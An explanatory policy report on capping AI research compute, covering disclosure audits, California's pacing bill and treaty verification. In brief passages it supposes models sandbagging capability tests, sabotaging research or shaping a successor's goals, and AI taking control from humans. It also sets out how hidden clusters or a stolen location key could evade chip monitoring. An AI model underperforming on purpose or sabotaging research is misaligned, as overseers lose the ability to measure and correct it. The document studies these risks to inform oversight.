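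Division does have drawbacks for the companies. Each half has fewer chips, so its largest training run takes twice as long, and the halves may duplicate each other's experiments. If they keep their discoveries secret from each other, research slows. But small experiments are easy to distribute, and a method that one half discovers takes almost no effort to copy. If the halves share what they learn, a limit per actor slows algorithmic progress less than one would expect from the cut in each company's fleet.

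A national or world total removes the incentive to split up a company, since the two halves together have as many chips as the whole. It also makes counting easier, because a regulator only has to count each chip once, by owner or location, without deciding whether the landlord or the tenant controls it. A national total can cover chips inside the country, but companies can then build abroad. It can instead cover all chips whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in the country, which includes foreign sites but requires other governments to supply the records.

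Somebody must then decide how to divide the permitted chips. If the five developers had to share 3 million H100-equivalents in proportion to what they used at the end of 2025, each would lose half its compute, leaving OpenAI with about 850,000 and SpaceXAI with about 300,000. With equal shares of 600,000, OpenAI would lose two-thirds of its compute and SpaceXAI almost nothing. Sharing by past use rewards whoever bought or rented the most before the limit, so companies that expected a limit would rush to get more chips. Equal shares would again give companies a reason to split up, because two companies would get twice as much as one.

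A government could auction the shares instead. A bidder would gain nothing by splitting into several companies, but the richest developer might buy most of the total and hold a larger part of the world's research compute than it does now. To prevent that, the government would have to cap each bidder's holdings, and it would again have to decide which bidders are really the same company.

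## Can research compute be limited without limiting all compute?

A government could limit research compute alone by capping the share of compute that a company uses to make AI more capable, and requiring outside auditors to check the company's records. Customers would keep their service and might get more of it. But no company has worked under such a cap, and enforcing one is harder than counting chips, because auditors have to find out what each chip was used for.

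A holdings limit avoids this problem by letting the company decide what to cut, but the company could then protect its research by cutting service to customers. In 2025, research took about 60 percent of what Anthropic spent on research compute and inference. If a limit had halved that total, Anthropic could have kept 83 percent of its research by no longer serving customers. A company that split its compute evenly between research and inference could have kept all its research. Few companies would stop serving customers, because customers help pay for the chips, but one that expected to automate AI research within a year might accept the lost sales. The limit would also take computing power from uses that do nothing to advance AI, such as a hospital summarising patient records.

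In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof also sees serious drawbacks in other blunt measures, including taxes on tokens, moratoriums on data centres and six-month pauses in training. A pause adds time at whatever level AI has reached when the pause begins, which may not be when extra time is most useful. felipecalerof would start with a hard cap on the total compute that companies use for research, add further restrictions in layers, and tax the deployment of models according to their capabilities.

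### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project worked out several options for the US government in August 2026. The simplest is a temporary pause, during which companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers and would have to leave idle whatever they could not sell. Auditors would have little to classify, since any research job would be a violation. Companies could still prepare for the end of the pause by generating training data before it starts, and their engineers could keep making inference more efficient.

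The next option requires a company to use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. The AI Futures Project chose to require publication because it doubts that a regulator could reliably tell safety research from capability research. The company knows far more about the work than the regulator, and most projects probably involve some of both. If a company has to publish its code and results, it pays the full cost of any capability research it does with that compute but shares the benefit with all its competitors.

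Publication can also make safety research less useful, because a company may not want to use its best models and code in experiments that it has to publish, and research on outdated systems is less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore allow exceptions, for example for code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask the auditors for others. It would also start with a safety share of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and raise it to 25 percent once the rules seemed to work.

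The AI Futures Project assumes in its projections that the published safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute spent on them directly. If only 5 percent is left for capability research, this doubles the effective share to 10 percent. The model of a tenfold cut in research compute suggests that a k-fold cut makes progress about k^0.78 times slower. For a company that used to spend 64 percent on capability research, progress would be 7.3 times slower at a true share of 5 percent, but only 4.3 times slower if the effective share is 10 percent.

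Instead of setting minimum shares, the government could forbid companies from using any model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended. Compared with minimum shares, this would allow faster progress at first and slow it more at high capability levels. It would also delay the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor's goals.

The AI Futures Project would ideally limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the law would require companies to keep it below, for example, 1 percent a month. A company could then move faster if it used safer methods. But the assessors would have to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, while companies pressed them for low estimates. A government could also abuse the estimates to punish a company it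 disliked, which is harder to do with a compute share that applies equally to everyone.

### From job logs to a public report

In November 2026, Larsen and Dean published a four-step plan for how a company could show what its chips are doing. They call the result verified compute allocation disclosures.

The company first logs every job on its chips, including the number of GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), the type of chip and the time. For a research job, the log also lists the owner, the code and data, the AI agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job itself started. An auditor can use these records to trace an experiment back through a series of agents to the project it served. For a customer's job, the log also lists the model, the number of tokens and whether any of the exchange was later used in training. It includes the transcript unless the company has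 agreed with the customer not to keep it.

Next, the company converts the hours to a common unit such as H100-equivalents. AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs. Capability research includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and any inference that supports this work. The company also estimates how much compute was idle because machines were broken, held in reserve or newly delivered.

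The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities, the chance that 30 picks include at least one capabilities project is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent. If only a fiftieth did, the chance is 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognise the work from the company's own description.

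An outside auditor verifies the report. Larsen and Dean want a false report to have legal consequences. They would start by making the disclosures part of the safety framework that SB 53 already requires, and later move them into financial filings or a law with stronger penalties. They expect this to make chief executives and boards check their figures more carefully. It would not stop executives willing to lie, or employees who hid work from them.

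### How much time a 15 percent cap would buy

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that their 15 percent cap would delay an intelligence explosion by one year if it started in January 2027. They think a year is probably too short to prevent AI systems from taking control from humans, and want governments to use that time to agree on something more durable.

The delay depends mainly on how much of its compute a company now uses for research and how long the explosion would take without a cap. The table shows the added time in months, using the same rule of thumb, k^0.78, for a cap already in force when the explosion begins.

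| Research share before the cap | Explosion would take 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 percent | 6 | 13 | 25 |
| 50 percent | 5 | 9 | 19 |
| 30 percent | 2 | 4 | 9 |

Larsen and Dean's estimate of one year is close to the middle figure in the table's first row. The 64 percent is an illustrative number from their sample company, though Anthropic's share of spending in 2025 was similar. If a company already used most of its compute to serve customers, a cap would reduce its research less and so give society less time. But a cap that began well before the explosion would also slow progress toward it, which the table leaves out.

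All of this assumes that companies obey the cap. Larsen and Dean do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even under such a cap.

An error of 6 percent is small for a report on how a company uses its compute, but large relative to a cap of 15 percent. If the error is 6 percent of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15 percent could be using 21 percent, or 40 percent more than the cap allows. By the same rule of thumb, the 13-month delay in the table would shrink to about eight months. The error would matter even more under the August option, where the 5 percent left for capabilities could be 11 percent. With audits this accurate, outsiders would still know much more than they do now.

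### Work that is hard to classify

Larsen and Dean favor a strict rule that counts a job as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if its main purpose is safety. They argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as companies can't make large capability gains with the compute they are still permitted to use.

The strict rule puts some safety research at a disadvantage. Suppose a method for making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Compute spent on that method would come out of the 15 percent, where it would compete with experiments that could bring in more money. Companies would have a reason to prefer safety projects with no commercial value, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most. The AI Futures Project considered letting auditors estimate how much each safety project helps capabilities and adjusting the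 required safety share accordingly. That would penalise useful safety work less, but auditors would have to make the sort of judgment that publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

Making inference more efficient is another borderline case. If engineers make a model run twice as fast on the same chips, customers get cheaper service. But the company's research agents can also do twice as much within the 15 percent, and reinforcement learning speeds up too, because it consists largely of inference. A cap counted in GPU-hours therefore gets looser as chips are used more efficiently, much as a per-run cap does when training methods improve.

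Serving customers can also feed directly into research. A company can train its next model on its conversations with customers and learn from them which tasks the current model fails. Larsen and Dean therefore count customer work toward capabilities if its output ends up in training, even in paraphrase. In their sample company, this work takes 2 percent of compute, which raises the full capability share from 64 to 66 percent. After the reallocation, the full share is 20 percent, still above the 15 percent cap.

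The AI Futures Project's August proposal is stricter. Companies would agree not to train on customer data at all. They would also agree not to buy AI-generated data, because an outside firm could otherwise generate it as a paying customer and sell it back to the developer. A ban is easier to check than a count of how much customer data went into training. A count in GPU-hours may also understate the benefit, since a few conversations about difficult, realistic tasks can be worth more to a developer than a large amount of ordinary text. But the ban would prevent companies from using feedback to fix ordinary faults in their products.

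### Compute the auditors don't see

An audit of a company's logs shows only what happened on the chips that produced them. Lifland points out that auditors must separately check that the compute they can see went where the company says, and that the company isn't using any other compute. The second check requires an inventory of chips, so a cap on research compute needs the same rules about rented chips, partner clouds and subsidiaries as a holdings limit does.

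It also has to count AI services that a company buys for its research, which the seller logs as service to a customer. Otherwise, two competing developers could each do research using the other's services and both report a low research share. Larsen and Dean would have each company state in its reports that it does not use outside compute this way, so that a company that did would be filing a false report.

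The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors with access like that of senior employees would be enough for enforcement within one country. If penalties were harsh enough, interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers might even suffice. A research programme large enough to matter needs many people, any of whom could report it. That is less true if AI agents do most of the research, because a small team could then direct a large programme. Technical checks would rely less on people, but *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) concludes that the tools for verifying workloads are not ready to deploy.

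### A fixed share of a growing fleet

A percentage cap lets research compute grow with the company. If the sample company's fleet quadruples in a year, in line with the growth of Anthropic's compute spending, 15 percent of the new fleet equals 60 percent of the old one, so the company will have almost as much research compute as before the cap. It will still have much less than it would without the cap, so progress will be slower than it would have been, though not necessarily slower than it is today.

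A company can also raise its research allowance by increasing its total compute. For every 850,000 chips that serve customers or do other permitted work, it may use another 150,000 for capability research. The allowance of a company like Google could double depending on which chips are counted. Fifteen percent of the compute DeepMind was using at the end of 2025 is about 240,000 H100-equivalents, while 15 percent of everything Google had running is over 500,000. A laboratory without products would be much worse off, because it would have to find customers for most of its chips, leave them idle or give them up.

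A ceiling in H100-equivalent hours instead of a percentage would solve these problems. It would also treat companies the same whether they have a huge cloud business or none. The AI Futures Project lists absolute limits among the alternatives. However, someone would have to choose the number, and a single number for all companies might not restrict the smaller ones at all.

Another of the AI Futures Project's reservations about constant percentages is that most of the extra time they provide comes while AI systems are still relatively weak. Extra time would be more valuable late in an intelligence explosion, when the risks are greater and AI systems can do more to help with safety research. The project therefore wants the government to measure the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the percentages as capabilities rise. Companies might make their models perform badly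 on the tests, but the project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for example by training a model briefly on research tasks to see whether its scores jump.

### Waiting for a threshold

Lifland distinguishes unconditional pacing, such as a 10 percent cap on research compute throughout an intelligence explosion, from conditional pacing, which depends on test results or risk assessments. The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank behind the report by Fist, Khan and colleagues, favours conditional pacing. The government would identify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks, set thresholds for them, and encourage any company that crossed one to move compute and staff into serving customers, developing new applications, making AI safer, or protecting society against its misuse. Under such a policy, IFP notes, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

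IFP favors waiting because more capable models could speed up economic growth and help find cures for diseases, and a cap would delay those benefits whether or not the danger is real. The evidence of danger is also mixed. Anthropic's tests suggested that capabilities had been growing faster since its Mythos models, but as of August 2026 Epoch AI's tests showed no recent acceleration. IFP thinks even fully automated research might only sustain the current trend. In that case, a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would give up a good deal of progress for little added safety.

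But if progress does accelerate suddenly, a threshold may give too little warning. A company that crosses it three months before the end of an intelligence explosion can't spend those months building a logging system and negotiating with auditors. A conditional cap therefore needs nearly all the same preparation. IFP supports much of it, including a consortium to develop verification technology and a fully verifiable data centre, but leaves open which activities the thresholds should cover and how long policymakers would have to act once a company reached one. Until someone settles these points, it is hard to tell how much time the conditional version would gain.

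Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about when a slowdown should begin. They all think companies should slow down sharply once AI can fully automate coding, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some think it would clearly be good to start now, while others think starting now would have a neutral or slightly positive effect. They all support an immediate trial of moderate pacing, so that governments and companies learn how to do it.

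A common objection to the cap is that American restraint would let China win. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need around a year to catch up even if US research stopped. Much of China's progress comes from imitating American models and using American algorithms, so slower American research would slow Chinese research too. On these figures, a year's delay would use up most of the lead, but not all of it if American companies kept improving under the cap. The United States could also lift the cap if China came close. The companies' chips would still be serving customers and could return to research within days. This makes the policy easy to reverse, but lifting the cap could therefore cause a sudden burst of progress.

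### California's bill

California may be the first government to vote on a cap of this kind. Senator Josh Becker's website announcement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, is dated 4 December 2026. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that Becker introduced the bill on 7 December, the first day of the 2027–28 session, and that the legislature has not yet considered it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is one of the bill's sponsors. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls the bill's restrictions "speed limits".

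The bill would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. Another provision would limit how much computing power companies put into making AI more capable. The state's Office of Emergency Services could set these limits, make companies wait before using models internally to automate AI research, and require a minimum share for reducing risks. Before each step, it would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. The bill combines Larsen and Dean's disclosures with the August proposal's minimum share for safety and a waiting period for new models.

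Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the cap would apply to the share of compute used for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Depending on the definition, this could be much narrower than capability research as Larsen and Dean define it. For example, it might exclude an experiment that a person designed and an AI agent carried out. A company could then keep a human in charge of each project and do most of its research outside the cap.

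The Office of Emergency Services would review the limits every quarter and could lower them to offset the growth of the companies' fleets. If a fleet grows fourfold a year, it grows by about 41 percent a quarter, so the office would have to cut the permitted share by 29 percent each time to keep research compute constant. A share of 15 percent would fall to 3.75 percent after a year. Making four such cuts, each with its own findings and review of alternatives, would be a lot of work for an agency that mainly handles disasters.

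Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories, which he did not name, and that the cost of the independent evaluations was still undecided. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a stricter package, introduced the same day, that would temporarily ban self-improving AI and require plans for shutting down unsafe systems in an emergency. With a ban, the state would not have to choose a percentage, but officials would still have to decide which research counts as self-improvement.

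## How do proposed treaties combine the two limits, and how would they be checked?

The most detailed draft treaties cap the size of a training run but generally let a country own as many chips as it likes. They require countries to register their chips so that inspectors can enforce the cap. One draft also forbids some AI research, because its drafters expect better algorithms to defeat any limit on compute alone. Inspectors would have to find nearly all the world's AI chips and then do the much harder job of establishing what those chips are doing.

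### A cap with yearly revisions

Andrea Miotti's 2023 draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, relies mainly on a per-run cap. States would forbid anyone, including their armed forces, to develop, own or use an AI system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits. The draft also bans human-level AI however little compute it takes, but includes no test for recognising it.

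The parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, because better algorithms would weaken it. If algorithms improved sixtyfold a year, the fastest estimate, each yearly review would have to cut the cap by 98 percent to keep capabilities level. The draft does not restrict research on better algorithms.

States would also report the size and location of their large concentrations of chips. The draft commits them to negotiate over an inspection agency, whose powers those negotiations would decide.

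### A cap, a register and a ban on research

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It sets the same cap, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's, and adds several other restrictions.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
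| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |
| Cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared and monitored facility |
| Research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train | Banned or monitored, as a technical body decides |

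The rule on older models exists because 50 to 100 models were already above the cap in mid-2025, and anyone can download some of them. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but they can forbid large improvements to them. The technical body could exempt work such as self-driving cars and medical technology from the cap.

The agreement lets a country keep any number of chips in declared facilities. The closest it comes to a holdings limit is that a council, initially made up of the United States and China, could limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

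The drafters think the cap would fail without the other parts. A country could train a banned model in secret if there were no register of chips, and the register would have to cover ever smaller clusters if research continued to make training more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a single H100 will be able to do work that now takes 16 in two and a half years. If it grows sixtyfold a year, that will take eight months. Progress can also come in jumps. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of normal progress. They also worry that entirely different kinds of AI might need few chips.

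Barnett, one of the four drafters, had reached a similar conclusion from the study of 36 innovations, which found that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Tillman's article for Forethought argues that limiting algorithmic progress through research bans would probably be ineffective while compute keeps growing, because many past methods gave larger gains in larger runs.

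The research ban also covers better AI chips, new ways to manufacture them, and methods for spreading training over many sites. The cap helps enforce this ban because a developer planning a run above 10²² FLOP must show inspectors its code and data, and may use only methods on an approved list. If the code contains a new method, somebody has probably done forbidden research.

But this check would miss research done in smaller runs. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study took less than a fifth of 10²² FLOP in total. To detect such research, the agreement relies on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with researchers.

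### Sixteen chips for two years

The drafters chose the cluster limit to fit the cap. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at twice its 16-bit speed, and 50 percent utilization. Each chip then does about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and the largest unregistered cluster reaches the cap in

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 730 days

With 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization, the run would take five years. A model would normally be out of date long before such a run finished, but it would not be if a ban on research succeeded.

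The lower thresholds have much less protection. Sixteen chips can reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring should begin, in about a week, and 10²³ FLOP, the limit for further training of older models, in 73 days. Ten such clusters training one model together could reach the full cap in 73 days if they lost no time to communication, which is why the agreement restricts research on distributed training. Inspectors might notice the traffic between the sites, but methods for detecting split runs work best on large customers of a few cloud companies.

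In a post about its choice of thresholds, MIRI concedes that clusters of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably. It also calls the cap a gamble, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. It therefore chose a cap slightly below the compute used for near-frontier models of 2025 such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One commenter on the post thinks 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 can perform that many operations in 28 hours at full 16-bit speed, so if the commenter is right, no compute cap could be enforced.

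### Proposals that allow more compute

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes limits of 10²⁷ FLOP to train a system and 10²⁰ FLOP/s to run it. The training limit is a per-run cap a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The running limit uses the same units as a holdings limit but applies to a single AI system, including any networks and software connected to it. It equals the rated speed of about 100,000 H100s, so a company with a million H100s could run ten separate systems at the limit.

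The running limit would allow a great deal of automated research. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 2 × 10¹² FLOP to produce each token, so 10²⁰ FLOP/s is enough for 50 million tokens a second, or a million copies of the model each generating 50 tokens a second. If the law counted all copies working on the same project as one connected system, the company with a million H100s could use only a tenth of its fleet to run agents on that project. The limit would hardly affect research agents if the law treated each copy as a separate system.

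In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that it recommends but does not predict. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. They would then move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's auditors could check on the other.

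Plan A would deliberately slow algorithmic progress and let more of the improvement in AI come from additional chips, because governments can see data centres and shut them down, while a new algorithm is easy to copy and hard to take back. Companies would have to publish their algorithms, which gives them less reason to pay for research that competitors can use. A per-run cap has the opposite effect, because companies that cannot make their runs bigger have more reason to look for better methods.

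*Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that this would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the deal then failed, companies could use all those chips to improve algorithms. One rule of thumb is that a k-fold cut in research compute slows progress by a factor of k^0.78. Applied in reverse, it implies that a hundredfold increase would make research about 36 times faster, although nobody has tested the rule on changes that large. The plan's safeguard is that each side could destroy the other's chips, but that works only if leaders are willing to act quickly.

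Someone at Lightcone who worked on the scenario favours a variant that would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithmic research continue at the slower pace that fewer chips allow. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, this person guessed that the variant would often gain 15 to 30 years. The variant is close to a worldwide limit on compute holdings. It would avoid both the build-up of chips and the need to police algorithmic ideas, but governments would give up much of the benefit of running existing AI models at larger scale.

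### Where the chips are and what they are doing

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) treats finding chips and checking their use as separate tasks. Enforcing a holdings limit mainly requires finding chips, while enforcing a per-run cap requires both tasks, because inspectors can't check chips they don't know about. Governments that adopted only a per-run cap would therefore still have to do most of the work of enforcing a holdings limit.

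New chips are the easiest to find. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the high-bandwidth memory that most AI chips need. Inspectors could count chips as they leave a few factories and follow them to data centres. But *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that some newer chip designs don't depend on high-bandwidth memory, so tracking the memory reveals little about those chips.

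For older chips, investigators would start with sales records from Nvidia and the companies that build servers. These records don't show where smuggled chips ended up, and MIRI's agreement puts the number of H100s already smuggled into China at between 100,000 and 1 million.

Once inspectors have counted the chips at a site, they can install cameras to make sure none leave. Future chips could also prove their location by exchanging messages with servers around the world. A signal takes time to travel, so a quick reply shows the chip is close to the server. But the chip signs its messages with a secret digital key, and a country that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

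Scher and Thiergart suggest a form of accounting to establish what the chips are doing. The operator records every job, and inspectors rerun some of them to check the records, then work out whether enough chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a banned run. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100s, which provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. At the speed MIRI assumes, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 1.3 percent of the total. To rule out a single violation, inspectors would have to account for almost 99 percent of the chip-hours. Larsen and Dean hope to reduce the error in company audits of compute allocation to about 6 percent, which would still be far too large to rule out such a run.

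A higher cap is easier to check, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more chip-hours than this data centre has in the 90 days. The cap in MIRI's agreement is low because the drafters want to keep AI well away from superintelligence, and they accept that this makes inspections harder.

Inspectors could also restrict the connections between chips. In one version, groups of 128 chips have fast links inside the group but only slow links to the outside. The slow links are fast enough to send text to customers but not to combine training updates from many groups. Inspectors would not need to see any code. But a group of 128 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months on its own, so the groups would have to be much smaller for MIRI's cap. The method would work well for a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, because one group would need 25 years to reach it.

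Many of the other tools are not ready. Rerunning jobs requires a computer that both countries trust not to leak their secrets. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a secure processor for monitoring an AI chip in under two years, and then add it to existing hardware. Until then, governments could rely on inspectors with physical access, or switch off any chips they could not check.

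Checking compliance is harder if existing AI systems can do research. MIRI's agreement lets countries keep running old models because, in August 2025, its drafters did not think that running them would contribute much to creating superintelligence. By October 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing nearly half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours. Inspectors who could tell training from inference would still not know whether a model was answering customers or improving algorithms. A holdings limit does not depend on that distinction because it reduces the chips available for both uses.

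### Hidden clusters and military sites

The next table shows how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the cap in MIRI's agreement and when the drafters expect governments to have registered those clusters. The times to reach the cap assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, electricity use |
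| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, electricity use |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, inspections |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, undercover purchases |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Undercover purchases, payments to owners |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts, not counting cooling. A cluster of 100 needs only 70 kilowatts, which is easy to hide in an ordinary commercial building. Early in the schedule, a cluster of 900 chips could complete a banned run in 13 days, but the drafters allow up to 100 days to find it.

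Even a small share of missing chips matters a great deal under a low per-run cap. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If Plan A's tracing had missed 1.5 percent of that computing power, the equivalent of 300,000 H100s would have been unaccounted for. Gathered in one place, those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and 10²⁶ in four days. Under a limit on the world's total compute, missing the same chips would mean an error of only 1.5 percent.

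The danger from hidden chips also depends on how much training everyone else is allowed to do. In a summary of their podcast about Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox report that its authors think a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. That is plausible while the open projects have far more compute and keep improving. But MIRI's agreement caps lawful training at 10²⁴ FLOP, so a secret project could overtake lawful projects with a few thousand chips. *Additional research for Plan A* also describes "substantial uncertainty" and differing intuitions about secret projects within the AI Futures Project's team.

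Military and intelligence sites are the hardest to check, because a government may refuse to let foreigners inspect them even if it has nothing to hide. MIRI's agreement would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access at such sites. Barnett suggests that satellite images, power lines and purchase records could show whether a site has received many chips. This evidence suits a holdings limit better than a per-run cap, because it roughly indicates how much computing a site can do but not which jobs it runs.

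### Surveillance, decisions and enforcement

A government that tracks chips and researchers for safety could use the same powers to control its citizens. MIRI's drafters acknowledge this, but argue that the current path is worse because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They propose narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries. Their reply is persuasive only to someone who already thinks superintelligence may arrive soon, since anyone who doubts that would be accepting new surveillance to prevent a distant danger.

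The research ban is the most intrusive part. The drafters estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Governments would interview people with relevant skills, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations. Restricting what researchers may tell one another could also make it harder for outsiders to judge how dangerous AI is. A member of the AI Futures Project gave this reason for leaving stricter limits on speech out of Plan A, after a commenter complained that researchers could still share discoveries that make AI dangerous on ordinary hardware.

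Other critics doubt that the two countries could settle disputes. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A still requires each side to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors, and whoever decides what counts as evidence. Each side must also trust the other not to use inspections to spy. Friedman adds that, by the project's own assessment, core work on verification has not started or is not on track.

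Under MIRI's agreement, inspectors may not take data or storage devices away from a training site, which reduces the opportunity for spying. An accused country has five days to explain itself, and must open a suspected site within 24 hours of an order to inspect. The head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately for 30 days, which is much faster than waiting for a yearly conference.

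But the United States and China must both consent to any inspection, so each can block inspections of its own sites. A refusal would look suspicious, and both countries would keep gathering intelligence. The agreement does not specify what happens if they draw different conclusions from that intelligence.

Penalties begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, a country could sabotage another's AI project or bomb its data centres, and the parties agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise while another country is bombing it. Barnett accepts that leaders may be unwilling to use force, which would weaken deterrence. But he expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own companies would also be worried enough to act against other countries.

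Other countries might have little time to respond to a violation. A country leaving MIRI's agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, according to MIRI's *Summary*, but one that broke it could train a banned model on 100,000 declared chips in three hours. The drafters considered destroying the world's AI chips, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided to keep the chips because running existing models is so useful.

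A ceiling on holdings would be a compromise, but it would have to be very low to stop a country from quickly exceeding a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run, since even 10,000 H100s could reach that cap in 28 hours. Cutting a country's holdings from 100,000 to 10,000 H100s would extend a 10²⁶ FLOP run from 12 days to almost four months.

### How governments could lose the option

Barnett's *The Closing Window* describes 15 developments that would make it harder for governments to impose a regime like MIRI's if they waited. It classes four as reversible, including companies' political influence and a state's refusal to allow inspections, and five as almost impossible to reverse. One of those five is continued algorithmic progress, because governments cannot make people forget a more efficient method once it is widely known.

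The spread of hardware is hard, but not always impossible, to reverse. A government that changed its mind could reveal a hidden data centre, but thousands of small owners would be much harder to trace. Most AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, but Barnett argues that this is less reassuring than it seems, because the number of untracked chips can grow even while their share stays small.

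The two trends also reinforce each other. If the stock of untracked chips doubled in a year while training methods became three times as efficient, the owners of those chips could do the equivalent of six times as much training. Better distributed training would let them combine more of it in a single model.

Barnett also worries that a company may train a model capable of automating AI research before any agreement begins. Training it might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The parameters of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and no one has found a way to prove that every copy has been deleted. Governments would then have to monitor what small clusters were running as well as what large ones were training. Interviews with human researchers would reveal much less, because the AI could do the forbidden research.

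Nobody knows in advance when these changes will go too far, so Barnett recommends acting before there is clear evidence of danger. Governments could require new chips to report their location, fund better monitoring tools, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also restrict chip-making equipment so that it spreads only to countries likely to accept inspections. None of these steps would stop a company from training a model today. Most would be useful for either kind of limit, because both depend on knowing where the chips are.

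## What do past limits on weapons tests, warheads and warships show?

Past arms treaties set limits on individual tests and weapons as well as on totals, and the limits on totals mostly worked better. A ceiling on the size of each nuclear test let the United States and the Soviet Union set off about 500 more explosions and go on developing warheads. A ceiling on the size of each cruiser, with no limit on the number, led navies to build as many large cruisers as they could afford. Countries mostly kept to limits on total warheads and battleship tonnage until the treaties ended, but those limits applied to finished weapons and did not restrict research.

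### A limit on each nuclear test

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It banned underground weapons tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but did not limit the number of tests.

The 150-kiloton limit came from a bargain inside the US government. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow, and overnight the secretary of defense insisted on at least 150. Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of these limits, so van der Vink and Paine think the government most likely chose 150 because it would disturb the American weapons programme least.

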